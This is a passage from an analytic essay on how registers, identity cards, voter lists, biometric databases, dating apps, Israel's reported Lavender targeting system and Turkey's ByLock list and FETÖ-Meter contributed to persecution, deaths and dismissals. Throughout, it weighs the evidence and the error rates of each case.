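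Lentz also designed an identity card, which everyone aged 15 or over had to carry from January 1942. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* explains that the special ink, glue and watermarked paper made the card very hard to forge. Police could detect even a good forgery by checking its number against the registers.

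During 1942 mayors sent the current addresses of Jewish residents to the German office that organised deportations. Most Jews then received a letter ordering them to report for departure, or police came to their homes to fetch them.

### Why survival differed between towns

Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes compared registration lists from 306 municipalities with a memorial book of the dead. Croes reports the results in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006).

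| Municipality | Registered Jews | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12% |
| Groningen | 2,881 | 23% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 24% |
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 46% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 64% |

These figures are slightly too high. Croes and Tammes counted people as survivors if the computer could not match them to a name in the memorial book, so a victim whose birth date was recorded wrongly could be counted as a survivor. Croes puts the average error at 2.5 percentage points, but it may be larger in some places. The University of Groningen's *Meer Joden in vijf Groningse gemeenten vermoord dan tot nu toe bekend* (2023) ("More Jews murdered in five Groningen municipalities than previously known") reports a recount that found a third fewer survivors than the earlier estimate of 15 per cent. Errors of that size are too small to explain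 the gap between Winschoten and Tilburg.

Registration cannot explain the gap in survival either, because every municipality carried it out in much the same way. Officials in the province of Zeeland began listing Jews in June 1940, months before the national order, yet 56 per cent of the Jews there survived, more than in any other province.

Croes and Tammes found that fewer Jews survived in towns with more pro-German policemen, whom they counted from dismissals after the war. Having a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. More Jews survived in towns with more Catholics and more Jewish converts to Christianity. Converts had friends in both communities, and Croes suggests that other Jews used those connections to find help.

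Later studies mostly support this picture. Tammes (2019), in *Associating Locality-Level Characteristics With Surviving the Holocaust*, analysed about 118,000 people in 102 municipalities. The odds of deportation were 7 per cent higher where the number of collaborating policemen was one standard deviation higher, and 19 per cent lower where the share of Catholics was one standard deviation higher. Surprisingly, the odds were also lower where more people had voted for the Dutch Nazi party, so these correlations are not necessarily causal.

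Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, offers a better explanation for the Catholic result, which is that religious minorities are more likely to protect other persecuted groups. Using data on 93 per cent of Dutch Jews, Braun found that living near a Catholic church helped people evade deportation in mainly Protestant regions, while living near a Protestant church helped in mainly Catholic ones.

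Croes particularly emphasises the hunt for people in hiding. About 16,100 Jews survived the occupation in hiding, but German and Dutch police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 others. In Belgium, where about as many people hid, at most 8,240 were caught. The hunt also varied within the Netherlands. Relative to the number of Jews in each district, the German security police in Amsterdam caught about ten times as many as their colleagues in Maastricht. In the province of Utrecht, loosely supervised Dutch detectives did most of the hunting, and they let many people go, sometimes for money.

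### How much the register explains

Croes concludes that the variation in death rates between Dutch towns contradicts the idea that Jews were doomed once they had registered. That is correct, but registration may still have raised the death rate. Because all the towns had a register, comparing them cannot show what would have happened without one. If registration had raised the death rate by 20 percentage points in every town, the differences between towns would be the same as if it had had no effect.

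Historians still disagree about what explains the national death rate among Jews in the Netherlands. J. C. H. Blom considered the efficient Dutch bureaucracy the most important factor, especially its near-complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller emphasise how the Germans ran the deportations. In Belgium, heavy pressure at the start frightened many Jews into hiding, while in the Netherlands the Germans relied more on deception and temporary exemptions. Croes doubts that exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam, where most recipients lived.

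Tammes compared the share of Jews killed in 21 countries and territories, some with registration and some without. Where officials had registered Jews before deporting them, the share killed ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Of the four places with no registration, Denmark lost under 10 per cent of its Jews, and the other three lost between 90 and 100 per cent. Overall, places with less registration had slightly higher death rates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

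This shows that killers did not need a register, but it is weaker evidence about whether a register helped them, because the places differed in many other ways. In Lithuania and Ukraine, German units shot Jews near their homes, in towns where Jews often lived close together and some local people were willing to point them out. The risk of death without the label, R₀, was already close to 100%. A survivor from Kavala said the registration there was unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish. In Denmark, German raids on Jewish community offices produced few names, but somebody also leaked the date of the planned arrests, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people by boat to neutral Sweden.

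Good records also appear to have sometimes helped the perpetrators. In Antwerp, 65 per cent of Jews died, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels. One historian attributes the difference partly to earlier registration of foreign Jews in Antwerp and more careful records of who had collected a yellow star. The Antwerp police were also more willing to round people up, which may have mattered more than the records.

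Dutch officials used statistics from the registration forms to question intermarried Jews' claims to exemption from deportation. The forms suggested that 18,886 Jews had non-Jewish spouses. Lentz's office thought this number was too high, and in September 1942 the occupiers made intermarried Jews register again. By late November, only about 9,500 had done so and gained exemption. Some of the original answers were mistakes, but Tammes thinks thousands more people might have escaped deportation if nobody had counted the forms.

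Comparing age groups gives a rough test of how much the identity card mattered. Children under 15 did not have to carry one, so they should have been easier to hide if the card was decisive. In the 2019 study, the youngest children, who did not have to wear the yellow star either, had lower odds of deportation, but so did people aged 15 to 30, who all had to carry a card. Their ability to travel, or to live without their families, may have outweighed the danger of carrying a card marked "J".

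Once people had gone into hiding, their registered addresses were of little use for finding them, but identity cards could still expose them because a forged card had to match the central files. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held those files, killing 59 employees. Anne Frank House reports that the destruction made it much easier to forge cards and care for people in hiding. By then, however, the Germans had already deported most of the Jews they would deport from the Netherlands.

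Of the three ways a label can matter, the Dutch register best fits the one where the label saves time and staff in a campaign already under way. The occupiers could have found many Jews through congregations, neighbours and informers, as they did elsewhere, but it would probably have taken longer, and hiding became easier after the spring of 1943. For some people with Jewish grandparents but no other tie to Jewish life, the label may have determined whether they were deported at all. It is unknown how many people died because of the register.

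### Rwanda's identity cards

In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials began recording on identity documents whether Rwandans were Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. The government kept the practice after independence, partly to enforce quotas limiting the positions Tutsi could hold. In the early 1990s, President Juvénal Habyarimana announced that the cards would no longer state ethnicity, but nobody carried out the change.

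After unknown attackers shot down President Habyarimana's plane in April 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of more than half a million people in three months, including about three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rwanda Justice After Genocide 20 Years* (2014). Soldiers, militias and tens of thousands of civilians took part. Many stood at roadblocks, demanded identity cards and often killed people whose cards were marked "Tutsi".

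The card was useful there because appearance did not reliably show who was Tutsi or Hutu. Colonial stereotypes described Tutsi as tall and slender and Hutu as short and stocky, but the groups had lived together and intermarried for generations. In *From Conquest to Consent as the Basis of State Formation*, Mamdani gives the example of Ntarama, where Tutsi made up as much as a third of the population. People there told him that a third of Tutsi daughters had married Hutu.

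Piton (2019), in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace* ("Does paper ward off the threat?"), describes testimony from the French trial of two former mayors. Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi, lost his papers before the genocide, and a clerk he played football with gave him a new card that said "Hutu", telling him it would be useful one day. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a card saying "Tutsi", but Ryaka survived. Another survivor, Eulade Rwigema, showed the court his old card, which he had laminated, and blamed it for his persecution.

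The killers did not always trust the cards. Tutsi had sometimes obtained Hutu papers to escape the quotas, and extremist newspapers had complained about forgeries for years. During the genocide, radio stations told people to check documents but also spread rumours about false ones. Killers therefore turned to body shape and to what neighbours knew. *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), Alison Des Forges's study for Human Rights Watch, reports that some Hutu were killed because they looked Tutsi. Killers at a roadblock reportedly mistook relatives of the prefect of Kigali, the capital, for Tutsi and killed them.

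A false card could protect someone only until somebody investigated. Piton retells Timothy Longman's account of Claudette, a young woman whose family had Hutu cards. In April 1994 people became suspicious and sent a delegation to her father's home region. The delegation learned that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. Neighbours killed her grandfather and father, and Claudette escaped to a convent.

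In most Rwandan villages, nobody needed to investigate who was Tutsi. *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* found that the main killers were ordinary civilians who often knew their victims personally. Straus surveyed convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and concluded that fear and pressure from other Hutu drove people to kill, while ethnicity was more of a background condition. Removing ethnicity from identity cards would not have protected a family at home if their neighbours had known them as Tutsi for decades.

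The effect of the cards therefore depended on where a person was. The ethnic label could determine who died at a roadblock among strangers, but in the victims' own villages it mostly recorded what everyone already knew. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people died in each setting because of a card. Tutsi who escaped from their neighbours then had to pass roadblocks, where the card became dangerous. Without ethnicity on the cards, more people might have been able to flee, even if just as many had been attacked at home.

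### Voter lists in Indian riots

Indian electoral rolls do not state religion, but they give addresses alongside names that often reveal it.

After two Sikh bodyguards assassinated Prime Minister Indira Gandhi on 31 October 1984, mobs killed at least 2,733 people in Delhi over the next few days, by the official count. Nearly all were Sikhs. *Twenty Years of Impunity* (2006), by Jaskaran Kaur for the human rights group Ensaaf, cites survivors' affidavits and other testimony that organisers used voter lists, ration lists and school registration forms to find Sikh homes. Most Sikh men use the name Singh, but so do many Hindus, so somebody with local knowledge must have checked the names. "Kaur", a common name for Sikh women, identifies Sikhs more reliably.

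Attackers also had easier ways than lists to find many of the victims. Sikh men often wore turbans and beards, and some of the worst killings were in neighbourhoods with streets known to be Sikh. A list would have been most useful for finding a single Sikh household among Hindu ones, especially if the attackers came from another part of the city.

In Gujarat in 2002, a fire on a train killed 59 people, most of them Hindu pilgrims, and mobs then attacked Muslims across the state. The government later counted 790 Muslims and 254 Hindus among the dead. Human Rights Watch reported in *"We Have No Orders to Save You"* (2002) that attackers in the city of Ahmedabad had computer printouts of the addresses of Muslim families and businesses, and that some of this information came from the municipal corporation. However, two of the deadliest attacks were on Naroda Patiya and the Gulbarg Society, where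 the mobs did not need an address list because both were well known locally as places where Muslims lived.

Attacks on businesses are better evidence that somebody had records or inside knowledge. Fact-finding groups described mobs burning Muslim-owned restaurants that had Hindu-sounding names. A passer-by could not have recognised the owners' religion, though a competitor or former employee could have identified them as Muslim without a printed list.

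The evidence for lists in both riots is mainly testimony, but it comes from many witnesses, so it is reasonable to believe that some attackers carried them. Unlike in the Netherlands, researchers have no recovered list to compare with the houses attacked and spared. A state-appointed commission on Gujarat also rejected the view that the riots were organised, though victims' groups dispute this. If the reports are right, the lists mostly saved attackers time, but they may have determined who was attacked in mixed streets where the mob knew nobody.

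### Biometric records in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of databases that the previous government had built with foreign money. One was a payroll system for the army and police, with about half a million records. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (2021) that each profile had at least 40 fields, including the names of the recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. An identification number linked the profile to fingerprints and other biometric data held elsewhere.

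These records label people by past service in the security forces, not by ethnicity. Unlike a paper list, a biometric record can identify a former soldier by his fingerprints even if he has thrown away his papers and gives a false name at a checkpoint.

Reprisals against such people are well documented. The Human Rights Watch report *"No Forgiveness for People Like You"* (2021) describes the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in four provinces within three months of the Taliban takeover. The UN mission in Afghanistan later recorded 218 killings of former officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023. Taliban leaders had announced a general amnesty and denied ordering revenge.

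Human Rights Watch found that Taliban forces had used employment records the government had left behind to identify people for arrest and execution. The link to biometric data is much less certain. In 2022 Human Rights Watch said that the Taliban might also have used biometric data in some cases, but did not establish how many. Other exposures of biometric data have no known victims. In one, German security researchers bought old American scanning devices on eBay and found names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on one of them, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. Anyone with a little money could have obtained the same data, but there is no sign that the Taliban did.

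In February 2022 a British Ministry of Defence official mistakenly sent out a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. A review by Paul Rimmer, a former senior intelligence official, concluded in 2025 that the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely for being on the spreadsheet, partly because they already had so much information from the former government. In the terms used earlier, Rimmer thought that R₀ was already high. Some of those affected disagree. In a survey submitted to Parliament later that year, 49 of 231 respondents said that a relative or colleague had been killed because of the leak. The respondents could not be sure why the killers had chosen their victims, and people who had lost someone may have been more likely to answer.

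The Taliban would learn little from a payroll record in a former soldier's home village, where neighbours know he served. But if he has moved to Kabul under another name, a fingerprint match could determine whether the Taliban find him. There is good evidence that ordinary employment records contributed to killings, but so far the evidence on biometric databases is mainly of risk.

### Refugee data passed to Myanmar

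The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar, had long dealt with official documents before more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017. Fortify Rights' *Tools of Genocide* (2019), based on more than 600 interviews, describes how Myanmar's authorities tortured or otherwise coerced Rohingya into accepting National Verification Cards, which effectively denied them citizenship. The cards themselves were part of the harm, because taking one meant accepting the status of a foreigner. Biometric Update's *Fortify Rights links personal ID documents listing ethnicity with repression, genocides* reports that Fortify Rights compares these documents with Rwanda's identity cards. The comparison is limited, because soldiers in 2017 attacked whole villages they knew were Rohingya and had little need to check anyone's papers.

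In Bangladesh, the government and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered Rohingya refugees and took their photographs and fingerprints. Refugees needed the registration card to receive aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar details of at least 830,000 people so that Myanmar could decide who might return. Human Rights Watch reported this in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), after interviewing 24 refugees. All but one said UNHCR staff had never told them the data would be used for anything beyond aid. UNHCR replied that its staff had explained the purpose and asked for consent to share the data.

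The documented harms so far are fear and refugees' loss of any choice about their data. Some refugees hid in other camps when they learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, because they thought Bangladesh would force them back. In April 2025 Myanmar confirmed that 180,000 people on the lists were eligible to return, but this does not mean that any of them have returned.

The danger would become more serious if Rohingya refugees returned to Myanmar. The army would have photographs and family details of people who had witnessed its crimes, some of whom had spoken to investigators. It could already recognise a returning group as Rohingya, so the ethnic label would add little, but the personal details could help it identify particular witnesses or their relatives. No known attack has followed from the shared data, so this case does not yet fit any of the three ways a label can matter.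 If the army did attack witnesses in future, the records would probably determine who was harmed.

### Dating apps

Gay and transgender people are often impossible to recognise in the street, which gives them some protection in countries where police or gangs persecute them. Dating apps remove part of that protection because users have to tell strangers who they are in order to meet anyone.

For *"All This Terror Because of a Photo"* (2023), Human Rights Watch interviewed 90 LGBT people in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. It documented 20 cases in which security forces had entrapped people on Facebook or the dating app Grindr, typically by posing as someone interested in a date. Criminals used similar deception to blackmail people, knowing that a victim who went to the police might be arrested. The same year, a BBC investigation reported on Egyptian police files containing transcripts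 of officers' conversations with their targets.

Entrapment is one of the clearer cases in which a group label determines who is harmed. The police had often never heard of the person before the conversation and had no practical way to pick them out from thousands of others in the same city. The labels are also unusually precise because users apply them to themselves, so an app is a narrow proxy of the kind described earlier.

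Human Rights Watch also documented 45 arbitrary arrests in which officers searched phones for photographs, chats or dating apps. In *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022), Afsaneh Rigot examined prosecutions in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and found that many began when an officer stopped someone in the street, often because of the person's appearance or because the person was a refugee or a sex worker. The officer then searched the person's phone for evidence. An app on the phone could turn a brief stop into a prosecution, even though it had not led the police to the person.

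Interviews and court files cannot be used to estimate what share of users police entrap, because people who have had no trouble are unlikely to appear in either. They do show that all four links in the original claim, from the label to the arrest, have held in individual cases. The apps also benefit people who have few other safe ways to meet. Without the apps, some users would return to parks and bars, where police have arrested gay men for decades.

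### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza for assassination. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and then identified people with similar features, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often.

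In the reported process, as with the classifiers described earlier, commanders chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. Early in the war, the system marked up to 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. Another program alerted them when the man entered his home, and the military then bombed him there, often with his family. The officers said the rules allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in killing a low-ranking militant.

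According to the officers, the military approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If that precision held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them did not belong to an armed group. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so the false positive rate would be only about one in 600 people outside the armed groups. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, men with the same name as a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

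The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers accepted as membership. Sources told Abraham that the boundary of membership was vague and that the training data included some civil defence employees. A system trained on such examples could label an ambulance driver as a militant, and a checker using the same loose definition might have counted the label as correct.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts could partly overlap, since officers who spend only seconds checking a list can end up relying on it even if it is officially only an aid. But they conflict on whether the software predicted membership,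 and the military has not released records that would settle this.

Later reporting supports some of the surrounding account. *The New York Times* found in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the military had often relied on weak methods for finding and checking targets. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a file with at least 1,000 names that had led to students being marked as possible militants. The file, titled with the Arabic word for "finals", was a list of people taking an exam. The officer caught the mistake but feared that others had gone unnoticed.

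In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* described a classified Israeli database of 47,653 Palestinians whom military intelligence considered active in the two armed groups. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. This suggests roughly one in six of the dead were fighters known to the military by name. Some unlisted people may also have been fighters, and the military called the figures incorrect. The figures cover every kind of attack, so they do not measure Lavender's error rate. They are consistent with a campaign in which most of the people killed had no such label and died because they were near someone who did, or for unrelated reasons.

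From what has been reported, Lavender seems mainly to have saved time and staff. The military had already decided to attack members of armed groups, but officers said that investigating each junior member by hand took too long. Since the shortage of vetted targets had limited the bombing, faster labelling meant more strikes. A man whom the software wrongly marked could also be killed, along with his family, because of the label.

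A "fighter" label differs from an ethnic one because the laws of war allow an army to attack enemy fighters but never to attack people for their ethnicity or religion. A correct "Tutsi" on an identity card gave nobody a legitimate reason to hurt its owner, so greater accuracy could only help the killers. A more accurate list of fighters could in principle spare civilians, if the army also used it to limit its strikes. But Lavender reportedly scored nearly everyone in Gaza, so Palestinians with no connection to an armed group came under surveillance because of where they lived, and each faced some risk of being wrongly labelled a fighter.

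## People dismissed after being labelled

An employer who wants to get rid of a group's members already has every employee's name and address, and can dismiss people by letter. If membership is not visible, the employer must first find out who belongs. To identify members, Canada's government tried informants and a camera that photographed people's eyes to measure their pupils, and Turkey's used internet records and a spreadsheet.

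### Canada and the "fruit machine"

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, the Canadian government forced gay men and lesbians out of the civil service, the police and the armed forces. Officials called homosexuality a "character defect" and feared that Soviet agents could blackmail gay staff. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, investigated civil servants, and military police investigated soldiers.

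In the early 1960s the government supported research by Frank Robert Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, who hoped to detect homosexuality with laboratory tests. In one test, people looked at pictures, some of them erotic, while a camera photographed their pupils. Pupils can widen slightly when people see something that interests them, so Wake expected a gay man's pupils to widen more at pictures of men. Another test measured people's sweat and pulse while they looked at words with a second meaning in gay slang. Police officers called the apparatus the "fruit machine", "fruit" being slang for a gay man.

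The pupil test never worked reliably. Light affects pupils much more than interest does, and the pictures differed in brightness. Fear and embarrassment also widen pupils, and a civil servant whose job was at risk had good reason to feel both. The camera had trouble with people of different heights. Wake also needed heterosexual volunteers for comparison, but police officers were reluctant to take a test that might label them gay. The project ended in the 1960s without a usable test.

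Investigators relied on informants instead. Gary Kinsman and Patrizia Gentile describe in *The Canadian War on Queers* (2010) how officers watched bars and parks and pressed gay men to name others. By the late 1960s the RCMP had files on about 9,000 people, but this is the number of suspects, not dismissals. The armed forces probably discharged few people because of the machine's results, although some popular accounts say such discharges happened. The order that required the military to investigate and release suspected homosexuals dates from May 1967, when Wake's project was over or nearly over.

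Mistakes were unlikely to be discovered. A frightened informant might give any name, and the person named often never learned the real reason they had lost a job or promotion. The public learned much of the story only in 1992, when the journalist Dean Beeby obtained government documents about it. The government apologised in 2017 and the next year settled a class action, under which more than 700 people received payments. Many others had died by then, so the total number of dismissals is unknown.

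### The purge in Turkey

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers bombed parliament, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States whose movement had schools across Turkey and supporters in the police and courts. The movement denied involvement. The government calls it the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ.

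Anadolu Agency's *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019) gives an official count of 125,678 people dismissed from public service in Turkey. *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government, puts the total at 134,000 or more. Many people learned of their dismissal when they read their names in the official gazette.

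The label "FETÖ member", like "fighter" in Gaza, differs from an ethnic or religious label because a government is entitled to dismiss officials who plot against it. But Turkish authorities dismissed 34,393 people from the education ministry alone, compared with the 8,651 soldiers they said took part in the coup attempt.

Members of the movement did not carry cards, so officials used proxies for membership. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) lists the criteria for the dismissals, including using a messaging app called ByLock, sending children to certain schools, belonging to certain trade unions and paying money into Bank Asya, which had links to the movement. Neighbours and colleagues also supplied information.

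### The list of ByLock users

ByLock was a free app for encrypted messages. In early 2016 Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, gained access to its server in Lithuania and copied the data. Users had not had to give a name or telephone number, so officials needed another way to find out who they were. The European Court of Human Rights' *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes what they did:

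1. MİT identified nine internet addresses that the ByLock server used.
2. Officials searched Turkish internet providers' records for connections to those addresses.
3. They matched each connection to the person who paid for the mobile or broadband service.

A connection showed that some device had contacted the server, but not that the subscriber had sent a message. On a home broadband line, the device might have belonged to a relative or guest. The method also missed many users who had hidden their location with a virtual private network.

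The Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2021), an advocacy group, reports that the official number of users fell from 215,000 in 2016 to 122,000, then 102,000, and finally 90,500 in December 2017. Part of the first drop occurred because the original figure counted registered accounts, and one person could have several. The last drop came from a serious mistake.

Police detained Emre İper, an accountant at the newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, in April 2017 for supposedly using ByLock, but the forensic expert Tuncay Beşikçi found no record of the app on İper's phone. Cumhuriyet's *Conspiracy-busting expert’s finding will change the course of ByLock cases* reports that Beşikçi traced the false link to a single line of code. Other apps, including ones for music and prayer times, had connected phones to the ByLock server without their users' knowledge.

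In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that this had happened to 11,480 people. İper was one of them and had by then spent 266 days in jail, according to Bianet. The prosecutor blamed the Gülen movement, saying that a developer had redirected innocent people's phones to hide the real users among them. Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, reports that he promised to ask courts to release about 1,000 prisoners if there was no other evidence against them.

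The 11,480 people made up about 11 per cent of the 102,000 then on the list. The list's error rate was at least that high, because the figure covers only one kind of mistake, and officials acknowledged that mistake only after defence experts had found it.

Early in 2018 the government gave 1,823 people their state jobs back. MTV Lebanon's *Turkey reinstates 1,823 civil servants linked to app used by coup plotters* cites Anadolu as saying that the authorities had found "no membership, contact or link" to the movement. This is some of the best evidence, by the false-positive test described earlier, that people lost their jobs because of a group label, especially since they returned to work once officials withdrew it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the decree gave no reasons for the original dismissals, and some of the 1,823 may also have had accounts at a bank linked to the movement.

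### The government's case about ByLock

Even a correct list of ByLock users would be a list of Gülen's followers only if nobody else used the app. MİT had some good arguments for its conclusion that the app was for the movement's exclusive use. Users could not search for each other by name and had to exchange codes first. Hardly anyone outside Turkey used the app, and its makers had not promoted it commercially. MİT said about 15 million of the 17 million messages it had recovered concerned the movement's activities. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, including Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers.

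Police also reported that 5,922 of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network in law enforcement had used ByLock. That is 68 per cent, far above the share in the general population. But the comparison is partly circular if prosecutors charged some of these people because they were on the ByLock list.

Fox-IT (2017), a Dutch security company, examined MİT's analysis for an expert witness report. It called the quality of the analysis very low and found inconsistencies that suggested results or screenshots had been manipulated. Two Turkish forensic experts pointed out that anyone could download ByLock from an app store, and that Snapchat and Telegram also deleted messages automatically. IntaForensics, a British company hired by Turkey's justice ministry, agreed with the government on some points. It found that interest in the app was largely confined to Turkey and that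 anonymity seemed to be a main aim of its design.

Most regular users were plausibly followers of Gülen, but that would not show that they knew about the coup, or that every subscriber on the list had used the app. Police said in 2020 that prosecutors had never charged anyone merely for downloading it. In dismissal cases, however, officials treated downloading an app as evidence of a link to terrorism, without further proof, according to Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2018).

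### The FETÖ-Meter

The Turkish navy scored people with an Excel spreadsheet. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı designed the system, known as the FETÖ-Meter, to find secret followers of Gülen among serving and retired officers. He said his office could get data from other government bodies by written request. It collected bank, telephone and internet records and profiled at least 810,000 people, including officers' spouses and children.

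A journalist close to the government published the scoring card in 2018, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. Turkut and Yıldız reproduce the criteria, some of which appear below.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organisation the government later closed | 3.0 |
| Belonging to a union or association the government later closed | 2.0 |
| Having a relative dismissed by emergency decree | 0.05–2.5 |
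| Having a relative who used or downloaded ByLock | 0.5–2.0 |
| Having an account at Bank Asya | 0.05–2.0 |
| Graduating from military school with high marks | 0.1–0.2 |
| Divorcing in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Marrying after little or no engagement | 0.05 |

A score below one meant monitoring, and a score between one and two meant a thorough investigation. An officer who scored between two and three faced suspension or dismissal, and a score of three or more called for dismissal. High exam marks counted against officers, apparently because the government accused the movement of stealing exam papers for its members.

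Using ByLock was alone enough for dismissal, so an officer whom the faulty list wrongly linked to the app would have lost their job under these rules. If the officer's brother was also in the navy, he could be dismissed too, even if neither brother had any connection to Gülen. He could receive up to 2 points for having a relative who used ByLock and up to 2.5 more once the government dismissed that relative by decree, and the total of 4.5 was enough for dismissal.

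The number of people dismissed because of their scores is uncertain. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals they count to the FETÖ-Meter, but Statewatch's *Turkey*, a press release for the same study, gives a figure of more than 13,000. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish navy algorithm detects 4,500 allegedly Gülen-linked officers among 800,000 profiled* suggests a smaller number for the navy. The claim about all military dismissals is too broad, because the study relies mainly on interviews with ten dismissed naval officers, the army had its own scoring tool, and the FETÖ-Meter office opened only on 11 September 2016, after the first dismissals.

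Some accounts also cast doubt on whether the scores decided anything. Yaycı called the system a "decision support program". One of the interviewed officers, who had worked in his office, said the job involved copying names from older lists, including those of dead people. The journalist Cevheri Güven quotes a source who said the software identified one colonel, whose name somebody then removed from the list of suspects. If these accounts are right, people used some scores merely to justify choices they had already made.

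However, five of the ten officers interviewed had received promotions or important posts after the coup attempt, so their superiors probably did not suspect them then. A score is one plausible explanation for what changed before their dismissal.

### Appeals and the Yalçınkaya ruling

In 2017 the government set up a commission to review dismissals. It received 127,292 applications and approved 17,960, or 14 per cent. The approvals are a poor measure of how many dismissals were mistaken. The president and ministers appointed most of the commission's members, and the commission turned down many people whom courts had acquitted or prosecutors had never investigated.

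According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, officials also put confidential codes beside dismissed civil servants' names in the social security and employment agency databases, which discouraged private employers from hiring them. Many took unregistered work without insurance.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. The authorities suspended him a week after the coup attempt and later dismissed him. Police identified him as a ByLock user in a report of 5 September 2016. MİT had begun sharing its ByLock data that May, so the data may have contributed to his dismissal, but there is no record that it did. The ByLock evidence was decisive at his trial, where judges convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. They also cited his bank account and his membership of a union and an association that had both been legal.

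The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 European countries, ruled in his favour in September 2023. According to the court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), the judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law. The offence required him to have joined knowingly and intentionally, but Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of this. The judges also found, by 16 votes to 1, that his trial was unfair, partly because he never had access to the raw ByLock data and the Turkish courts did not explain why. They agreed unanimously that using his union membership against him had violated his freedom of association.

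Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the decision unacceptable. Euronews (2023) quotes him objecting that the European judges had re-examined evidence that Turkish courts at every level considered sufficient. About 8,500 similar applications were pending at the time, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023).

The Court has since repeated its findings many times. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports a ruling in favour of 239 people convicted over ByLock. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that rulings in December 2025 covered another 2,420 applications. Samanyolu Haber's *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026) ("European Court precedent against Turkey") reports three more rulings that September, covering 947 people. Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of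 parliament, then called for a law allowing new trials for people convicted over ByLock.

In May 2026 the Court extended its reasoning to other evidence. Şaban Yasak had supervised students in the movement's education network until 2014. Turkish judges relied on witnesses, his employment, telephone records and a bank deposit of 2,000 lira (Yeşil, 2026, *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*). At the hearing, the government conceded that none of the acts attributed to him had been illegal at the time. The Court again ruled against Turkey, by 11 votes to 6, because the Turkish judges had not shown that Yasak knew the movement had become what the government considered a terrorist organisation. The dissenting judges thought the majority was reassessing evidence, which is normally a task for national courts.

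Those rulings concern criminal convictions, so they do not settle whether the dismissals were lawful. An employer may reasonably dismiss someone, such as a codebreaker who seems disloyal, on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need. In cases about dismissals, the European Court of Human Rights has mostly criticised Turkish judges for failing to examine the employer's reasons. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR rules Turkey violated right to a fair trial in 3 cases* describes one public employee, Yıldırım, who lost a job solely because of alleged links to the movement. The workers in the Court's *Onat and Others v. Türkiye* were labourers employed by private companies on municipal contracts.

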